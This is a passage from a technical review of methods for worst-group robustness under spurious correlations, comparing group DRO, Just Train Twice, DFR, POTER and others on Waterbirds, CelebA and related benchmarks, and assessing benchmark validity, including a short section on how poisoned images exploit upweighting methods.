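Group DRO has the highest mean only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting, while group subsampling averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Subsampling its six groups to equal size leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, a large loss of data to remove a cue that affects so few of them. Group DRO can change the weights by a smaller amount.

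Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying group subsampling first. It took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depends less on regularisation, because discarding examples changes which ones the network has to fit. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. They advise against class subsampling, which can discard most of a rare group by accident.

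### Why ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds

In Sagawa et al. (2019), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 27.7 points higher than ERM's. In this comparison the gap was only 1.6 points, mostly because ERM's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 85.5%.

Both teams fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the likely cause is tuning. The 2019 search covered penalties and stopping times. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of images per gradient step), which ranged from 2 to 128. Their best ERM setting used batches of 4 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and reached its peak after about 257 epochs, so early stopping can't explain the score. Their five best settings had an average batch size of 4 and scored between 79.4% and 85.6%, so the result wasn't due to one lucky setting. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which can act as regularisation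 and may well have helped, but neither team varied batch size alone.

The best ERM setting on CelebA used batches of 128 and a penalty of λ = 0.1, and scored 79.7%. The 2019 study had tried the same penalty with a learning rate one-tenth as high, and ERM scored 37.8%. The penalty shrinks the parameters at each step in proportion to the learning rate times λ, so the same λ shrank them about ten times as much per step in the later study. The two studies also chose the epoch differently, so this may not fully explain the gap. On MultiNLI, ERM scored 67.6% with the larger search, only slightly above its 66.4% in 2019.

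The 85.5% for ERM comes from using validation group labels to choose the best of up to 18,000 combinations of setting and epoch, so a developer without group labels should not expect to match it. It is still the right baseline for a new method tuned on the same labels. If researchers tune their own method for worst-group accuracy but copy the 60% or 63.7% for ERM, they credit the method with gains that tuning alone could provide.

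### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, tries to find the rare groups in the training set without group labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. Call this error set E.
3. Put λ copies of each example in E into the training data.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged data with ERM.

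Up to a constant, the second model minimises

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The method assumes that a model trained this way relies on the spurious cue and so makes most of its errors where the cue fails. T matters a great deal because a model trained too briefly makes errors of every kind, while one trained too long memorises the exceptions and leaves E nearly empty.

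On Waterbirds, E contained 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These images made up only 19.1% of E, which implies that E had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also published how over-represented each group was in E, and these ratios give its approximate makeup.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 49 | 19% |
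| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. The first model misclassifies many of them because waterbirds are the smaller class. JTT therefore balances the classes as well as the groups, which may be why class reweighting did just as well on the Waterbirds dataset in the comparison above.

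The error set is still useful. In the original data, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the images with a land background and 85.2% of those with a water background. With λ = 50, one of the values that Idrissi and colleagues tried, these shares would be 40% and 68%, so the background would still help predict the label, but far less.

Liu and colleagues reported that JTT reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for their ERM models. JTT closed 73% of the gap between ERM and group DRO when averaged over four datasets, but less than half of it on MultiNLI. JTT's mean advantage over the more heavily tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues was 0.6 points.

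JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues tuned it with validation group labels. Without those labels, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6%, according to figures that Luo and colleagues took from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues' own ERM model scored 44.6%.

### Inferring groups with no group labels

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* starts from the same observation about early errors and also replaces the validation labels. Its method, neural classification trees (NCT), first trains a network with one output per class. It then splits each class into an "easy" part, with the training examples the network classified correctly, and a "hard" part, with the rest. This gives four outputs on Waterbirds, and the network is trained again to predict the right one. The method can then split again. The final prediction is the class that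 the highest-scoring output belongs to.

To decide when to stop splitting, NCT groups the validation images by the network's predicted output, computes the accuracy in each inferred group, and takes the lowest. This substitute for worst-group accuracy requires only class labels, and it was also used to tune the other hyperparameters.

The inferred parts matched the real groups fairly well. The hard landbird output captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird output captured 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard output for blond people captured 73.3% of blond men.

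The paper also derives when such splitting should work. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, and suppose the first model's prediction follows the cue except in a fraction ε of cases. Minority examples then make up

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

of its errors. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, that is 72%. The formula assumes that the model is equally reliable on both majority groups. JTT's error set shows how this can fail. It contained 13% of the waterbirds on water and almost none of the landbirds on land, so minority images made up only about 45% of it. If the core feature is as easy to learn as the cue, early errors may not identify the rare groups at all.

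### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which also uses validation labels in training itself. POTER builds a reference set, mostly from validation images of the minority groups, and compares the training images with it by optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Each training image gets a score f, which is low if the image resembles the reference images of its class, and a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ is a hyperparameter. The network then trains once with these weights.

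The next table lists worst-group accuracies from recent papers. The SAGE, POTER, NCT and ERM rows are new results, and the others repeat figures from earlier work. Correct-n-Contrast infers groups from a first model's errors, then trains a second model to give images of the same class similar features. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of each image influenced a model's prediction.

| Group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Listed by |
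|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% | Jo and colleagues (POTER) |
| Validation, for training and choosing | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Validation, for training and choosing | POTER | 90.9% | 90.4% | Jo and colleagues (POTER) |
| Validation, for choosing only | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | Luo and colleagues |
| Validation, for choosing only | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | Luo and colleagues |
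| None | ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* |
| None | SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| None | NCT | 88.0% | 86.1% | *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* |
| None | ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | Luo and colleagues |

On Waterbirds, the best methods at all three levels are within a few points of one another. On CelebA, the best score without group labels is 4.3 points below POTER's, a gap that sampling error could explain. Group labels now seem to matter much less on these two datasets than the drops of 10 to 24 points in 2021 suggested.

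The levels are less distinct than they look in the table. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 minority images, compared with 240 in the training set, so a method that trains on validation labels, such as DFR or POTER, can learn from more minority examples than group DRO uses in training.

Methods that don't use group labels can still benefit from them indirectly. NCT tunes on the Waterbirds validation set, which is evenly split between backgrounds only because its creators knew each image's group. If that set were as skewed as the training set, NCT's proxy for worst-group accuracy would have far fewer minority-group errors to detect. SAGE doesn't use the validation set, but it takes its training settings from the 2019 study. SAGE also relies on CLIP to cluster images and on an image generator, both pretrained on large outside datasets.

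SAGE's own settings also affect worst-group accuracy. Luo and colleagues tested its synthetic balanced set separately, by using it to retrain the last layer of an ordinary ERM network. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1% with 8 generated images per cluster, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. They had fixed the number at 16 in advance and kept it, although 12 did better. Someone with a new dataset and no group labels would have no direct way to find the best number.

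Fine-tuned vision-language models are harder still to place in this table, because their pretraining and the class names they are given supply extra information. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to find minority examples. The method encodes the class names with CLIP's text network and removes the corresponding directions from the image features. A classifier trained on the remaining features has less information about the bird, so it relies more on the background, and a larger share of its errors are minority examples. With the same CLIP network, this method flagged about 102 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, while JTT flagged about 183, including 44 of them.

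Zhu and colleagues then train a linear layer to predict the inferred groups, correcting for group size, and add up the weights of the groups in each class. This trains less than 0.01% as many parameters as the full model has. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no training group labels. CLIP features alone don't guarantee a high score, since Yazdan Parast and colleagues got only 80.5% with them on Waterbirds.

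### When the validation set has two examples per group

If most of the benefit of group labels comes from using them in validation, the number of validation labels matters. Most datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) had only two validation images per minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

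Suppose one model is right on 80% of a group and another on 50%. If both are tested on two random images from that group, the worse model will score higher 11% of the time and tie 33% of the time. With dozens of settings to compare, some poor models will get both images right by luck.

The study's erratic results are consistent with this. On face photographs with a misleading watermark, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, although only 20% of the images that the tool put in one of the minority groups belonged there. According to the study, the most likely cause of such reversals is that there were validation groups with only two images, but it didn't test this by varying the size of the validation set. It also chose models by mean accuracy over groups, so it is indirect evidence about selection by worst-group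 accuracy.

A larger validation set can be expensive to label. Measuring a group's accuracy of 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points takes 64 examples from that group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, finding that many by random sampling requires labelling about 6,400 images.

The method that most often did best in the study doesn't use group labels, but it does need a human expert. It alters images so that the model's prediction changes, and the expert judges whether the true class has changed too. In the experiments, a model trained on balanced data replaced the expert, which gave the method information that the others lacked.

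### Hard examples can be poisoned or mislabelled

JTT and similar methods treat examples that are hard to learn as members of a neglected group, but such examples can also be malicious. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) added poisoned images to Waterbirds and CelebA. In their backdoor attack, the added images made up 1% of the training set. Each had a small trigger pattern and a wrong label, so that the trained model would misclassify any image containing the trigger.

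JTT put 98.5% of the poisoned images in its error set on Waterbirds and 99.9% on CelebA, compared with 94.6% and 96.7% of the real examples from the smallest group. To measure the harm, the researchers also ran JTT with the poisoned images removed from the error set but kept in the training data.

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary JTT | Attack success, poisons not upweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 20.4% | 0.5% |
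| CelebA | 97.7% | 0.3% |

GEORGE, a method that clusters a network's features and runs group DRO on the clusters, had the same problem. The attack succeeded on Waterbirds 15.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% when GEORGE didn't upweight the poisons.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a threshold on the loss can't separate poisoned examples from minority-group examples. Suppose a model gives landbirds on land an average probability of 99% for the correct label, the highest of any group. If an attacker relabels such images as waterbirds, the model gives the new label 1% on average. It will usually give real waterbirds on land more than 1% for that label, since they look like waterbirds. The poisoned images therefore tend to have the higher loss. The proof requires that the probabilities vary little within each group, and it covers attackers who change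 only labels.

Defences against poisoning make the opposite mistake, removing minority examples along with the poisons. EPIc, which removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of the others, removed most of the smallest group. On a 10% sample of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the ordinary defence and 54.8% when minority examples were protected from removal. On Waterbirds the differences were smaller, and mostly within the spread between runs. Combining a defence with a group robustness method didn't solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, and looser ones left enough poison for the robustness method to amplify.

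Even when group labels are recorded, ordinary labelling errors can fill a small group with wrong examples. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels for their POTER experiments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. Flipping 10% relabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members. If the groups follow the recorded labels, most of the extra weight group DRO gives this group goes to mislabelled examples. POTER's accuracy fell only to 89.4%, because a mislabelled landbird doesn't resemble the waterbirds in POTER's reference set. That protection comes from the validation set, which had correct class and group labels in these experiments.

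## Do Waterbirds scores predict robustness on other problems?

The best method on Waterbirds can do no better than ordinary training (ERM) on another dataset. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues introduced SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, and gave every method the same tuning effort. When no method had group labels, deep feature reweighting (DFR) had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 11.5 points ahead of the next method. The table compares DFR with ERM on all 12 datasets.

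| Dataset | Contents | ERM | DFR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.8% | +34.1 |
| Waterbirds | Composite bird images | 69.1% | 89.0% | +19.9 |
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs | 57.6% | 73.7% | +16.1 |
| CXRMultisite | Chest X-rays | 50.1% | 60.8% | +10.7 |
| NICO++ | Common objects, plants and animals | 35.0% | 38.0% | +3.0 |
| CivilComments | Online comments | 63.2% | 64.4% | +1.2 |
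| MIMICNotes | Clinical notes | 80.4% | 80.2% | −0.2 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 82.1% | 81.4% | −0.7 |
| Living17 | ImageNet photographs, 17 classes | 27.7% | 26.3% | −1.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 68.6% | 67.1% | −1.5 |
| ImageNetBG | ImageNet photographs, 9 classes | 76.8% | 74.4% | −2.4 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 63.8% | −2.6 |

DFR beat ERM by more than ten points on four datasets and did slightly worse on six. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both involve detecting any abnormality in chest X-rays, yet DFR gained 34 points on one and nothing on the other.

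The design of Waterbirds may account for some of DFR's success there. Without group labels, DFR can balance only the classes when it retrains the last layer. But half of each class in the Waterbirds validation set is on land and half on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. If Yang and colleagues retrained the last layer on validation images, as the original method does, the backgrounds were balanced even without group labels.

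### Different problems under one name

The datasets also differ in what makes their worst group hard. Yang and colleagues describe an input x by its core features x_core and its attributes a, and use Bayes' rule to write the probability of a label as

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y).

They assume that the factor with only core features stays the same between training and use. The attribute factor can mislead a model through spurious correlation, where an attribute is associated with a particular label in training, or through attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare whatever the label. Class imbalance distorts P(y). The hardest case is attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

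Most real datasets combine several of these problems, so Yang and colleagues sorted each dataset by its dominant one. They then balanced the data either while training the features or while training the last layer, and compared the results with ERM.

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
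| Training of the last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with the other two problems. Waterbirds has a strong spurious correlation and class imbalance, with three landbirds for every waterbird, so it favors methods that work on those two problems.

### How far do rankings disagree?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared methods' published SubpopBench scores across pairs of benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

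That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table above, which covers methods without group labels, DFR also has the best score on NICO++, so Bell and colleagues must have used results from another setting. NICO++ scores are also very noisy. Its 17,483 test images are split among as many as 360 groups, or about 49 images per group. At a true accuracy of 35%, the measured accuracy of a group that size has a standard deviation of 6.8 points from sampling alone. The standard deviation across the methods' NICO++ scores was only 5.8 points, so chance could explain much of their order.

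Methods can also rank differently on benchmarks that look alike. Spawrious consists of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ways of choosing a small part of a dataset to train on. One, EL2N, scores images by the size of the model's prediction errors. With 10% of the data, it had the third-lowest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (31.0%) and the highest on Spawrious (74.6%). Its rank on Spawrious also depended on the amount of data, and with 50% it was second worst.

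Roder and Schweighofer found a larger reversal with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, which they used without further training. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 74.9% for ERM. On one of the hardest Spawrious tasks it reached 79.9%, compared with 51.3% for ERM and 47.1% for group DRO. They suggest that CLIP's pretraining data included many photographs of dogs, and that dogs weren't strongly tied to particular backgrounds in that data.

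### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks don't measure robustness to spurious correlations at all. They propose three tests:

- **ERM failure.** ERM must do much better on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing for a robust method to fix.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

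The last test needs a measure of difficulty. Normalised mutual information, the measure of association used earlier, depends only on how often labels and attributes occur together. It would stay the same if someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise, although a network could then no longer use the background. Bell and colleagues want a measure that also reflects how easily a given network can learn the attribute and the label. They train one model with ERM and one with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compute

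K = log [ P(correct labels | worst-group images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | worst-group images, ERM model) ].

K is high when discouraging a model from using the cue makes it much better on the worst group. For Waterbirds, K is 1.32. If K is a natural logarithm averaged over images, as its size suggests, the reweighted model typically assigns the correct label a probability about 3.7 times as high as ERM does.

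K changed as intended when the data were altered. It rose as the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA became stronger and when noise obscured the birds, and it fell when noise obscured the backgrounds. Changing the learning rate or batch size had little effect on how datasets compared on K. Wrong attribute labels made K less reliable.

The table gives the results for eight benchmarks. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as their K values move apart, so higher values are better.

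| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy between groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points | 5.3 points | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
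| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds passes all three tests. Its convergent validity is probably partly due to Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with the Waterbirds scripts, using streets and farmland as backgrounds. Citybirds has the same K and group sizes as Waterbirds, so close agreement between the two is little evidence that Waterbirds scores predict robustness on unrelated problems.

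ImageNetBG clearly fails, since ERM is almost equally accurate on all of its groups. These groups are just the classes, because the dataset has no attribute labels.

The case against MultiNLI is less convincing. MultiNLI fails only on convergent validity, and that test compares K values from BERT with K values from ResNet-50. Bell and colleagues themselves say that such values can't be compared, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason. Using K also requires that reweighting work. In the 2019 comparison, reweighting didn't work on MultiNLI, although group DRO did. Bell and colleagues recomputed K with group DRO and found a correlation of 0.97 with the original values, but many of those values came from altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, so MultiNLI could still be an exception.

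### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared the result with two simpler rules, which were to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over valid benchmarks only (sampling the groups equally).

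Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best score on five of the eight datasets, counting one tie. Most of the gains were small. On CelebA, the chosen method reached 87.4%, compared with 87.2% for group DRO. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different world regions, it reached 59.3%, compared with 58.7%. But on MetaShift, the chosen method was LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. It scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for equal sampling.

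Always sampling the groups equally gave an average worst-group accuracy of 72.3% over the eight datasets, slightly better than the closest-benchmark rule (71.8%) and group DRO (71.5%). Computing K also requires group labels and two trained models. Anyone who has those labels can compare a few methods directly on their own validation set, which seems a better use of them.

K may be more useful for deciding whether a spurious correlation is the problem. Vision models often do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, but Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects from around the world, has a low K. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods built for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce that gap.

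### The objection to CelebA

CelebA passes all three tests, but Bell and colleagues say nobody should use it for benchmarking. The task links hair colour to a binary gender that an annotator assigned from a photograph. They argue this reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

The objection doesn't depend on how well CelebA ranks methods. Researchers who dropped CelebA would still have a natural image benchmark in CheXpert, which has a lower K but almost the same convergent validity. However, CheXpert's groups also use patients' race and gender. Few researchers have followed the advice. In autumn 2026, Luo and colleagues still called CelebA a standard benchmark, and Jo and colleagues used it to test POTER.

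### Slower cues and more groups

Waterbirds has two classes, four groups and a spurious cue that networks learn very early in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SpuCo datasets, which don't have these simplifications.

In SpuCoSun, a model classifies scenes into four types, such as recreational or residential, and the cue is an object added by an image generator. Recreational scenes, for example, usually contain sports equipment, which is always a golf ball in the fast version. In the slow version it may be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball, so a network takes longer to learn the cue, though still less time than it takes to learn the scene itself. The usual object appears in 98.5% of each class's images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on both versions.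 SPARE and EIIL, like Just Train Twice (JTT), infer the groups from an early model.

| Method | Training group labels | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The slow cue hurts ERM less but is harder for JTT and SPARE to handle. When the cue takes longer to learn, the early model these methods rely on also uses some core features, so more minority examples end up in the inferred majority groups. Good results for JTT or SPARE on Waterbirds therefore depend partly on how simple its backgrounds are. EIIL's performance held up on the dataset with the slow cue, so this weakness doesn't affect all such methods equally.

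Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of groups. Averaged over all methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups. It was nearly 10 points on two datasets with eight groups and 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. They attribute the larger gaps mainly to the difficulty of finding hyperparameters that suit many weak groups at once.

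The trend can't be credited to the number of groups alone. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is impossible, because adding groups changes the data in other ways. SpuCoSun also has a stronger correlation and more classes than Waterbirds. Part of the gap comes from sampling error. With about 251 test images per group in SpuCoSun, a model whose true accuracy was 75% on all 16 groups would have a lowest measured accuracy nearly 5 points below that, on average.

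Group balancing had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on four of the study's five datasets, all except CelebA. When a class had several minority groups of the same size, group DRO gave them quite different weights, which Joshi and colleagues think leads it to overfit some of them. Waterbirds can't reveal this problem because each of its classes has only one minority group.

### When the smallest group itself changes

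Group DRO's guarantee assumes that each group stays the same between training and use. Jo and colleagues used the hierarchical extension of group DRO described earlier to test what happens when this assumption fails. They changed only the smallest group in each of three datasets. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In a dataset of coloured digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees.

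Their method prepares for such changes by training on altered features. Let z(x) be the features that the network passes to its last layer. The method minimises

max over q of Σ_g q_g · E_g[ max over z′ of ℓ(z′, y) ], where ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε / √n_g.

In each update, the algorithm moves an example's features one step in the direction that raises the loss. If they have moved farther than a limit, which is larger for small groups, it pulls them back to that limit. It then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does, but uses the loss at the altered features. The objective is somewhat too cautious, because some of the altered features may not correspond to any possible image.

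| Dataset | Group DRO, group unchanged | Group DRO, group changed | Extension, group unchanged | Extension, group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, group DRO lost 29.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while its average accuracy only fell from 92.6% to 92.4%. DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. The extension reduced the loss to 18.3 points but did not prevent it. On Waterbirds, both methods lost little accuracy when seabirds replaced waterfowl, so such changes would have seemed harmless from that result alone.

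Glasses may have reduced accuracy so much because the training set contained no blond men who wore them. Among men in that set, glasses perfectly predicted non-blond hair. If groups had been defined by hair colour, gender and glasses, the group of blond men with glasses would have been empty.

### When minority groups are missing from training

In their experiment without the minority images of Waterbirds, mentioned earlier, Roder and Schweighofer also tested their own method, AutoBackSwap. It creates the missing combinations of bird and background in three steps:

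1. Train a small network to find the bird in an image. People first label 287 training images for it, marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird.
2. Cut out the birds and fill the holes in the backgrounds with an image generator.
3. Paste each bird onto a randomly chosen background, with random changes of size, position and angle, and train an ordinary classifier on the results.

The table includes an earlier background-swapping method by Chang and colleagues, which needs an exact outline of the bird in every training image. The AutoBackSwap row is for the version that draws backgrounds from the whole training set without using labels.

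| Method | Worst-group accuracy with minority groups | Worst-group accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.1% | 91.7% |

DFR was the best of the established methods when minority images were available and the worst in the table when they weren't. AutoBackSwap, which relies on knowing where the cue is rather than on examples that contradict it, lost only 1.4 points without those images. The quality of its masks matters more than the quality of the filled-in backgrounds. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or an average colour lowered the score by only about two points, but masks that left the edges of birds in the background caused a much larger drop.

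Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for AutoBackSwap, because the method nearly repeats the way Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset. The method also did well on the synthetic vehicle images from its own paper, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ERM. AutoBackSwap reached 64.3% on the hard Spawrious task where CLIP reached 79.9%.

Swapping backgrounds requires a cue that can be cut out of the image. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses swapped backgrounds to train on a version of Waterbirds without minority-group images. The paper contrasts Waterbirds with CelebA, where gender and hairstyle are linked in meaning and a mask can't separate them.

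### Synthetic benchmarks and natural data

Waterbirds is useful for finding out why a method works, because researchers can strengthen the correlation, remove the background or delete a group while leaving the birds unchanged. Several results in earlier sections depend on such changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) introduces synthetic benchmarks for a different kind of model and recommends using these benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them. According to the paper, a finding should carry over to a real task if the same mechanism is at work there, but accuracies on simplified data may be too optimistic.

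A high Waterbirds score is good evidence that a method can stop a network from relying on a simple, known cue when some training or validation examples contradict it, but poor evidence that the method can handle unknown cues, many classes, or groups that change. A lead of two or three points on Waterbirds is no reason to prefer one method over another for medical images.

Results on natural data support this caution. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the *WILDS* benchmark showed that large accuracy gaps remain under natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. Natural benchmarks also have limits. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collected its spurious correlations from real errors, but one model made all of those errors on multiple-choice questions, and two team members judged the cases.

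*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labelling any of it, and found that they fail when groups come from a strong spurious correlation. On groups without one, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Developers still need labelled examples from the rare groups to find out whether a robustness method has worked on a new problem with a strong spurious correlation.
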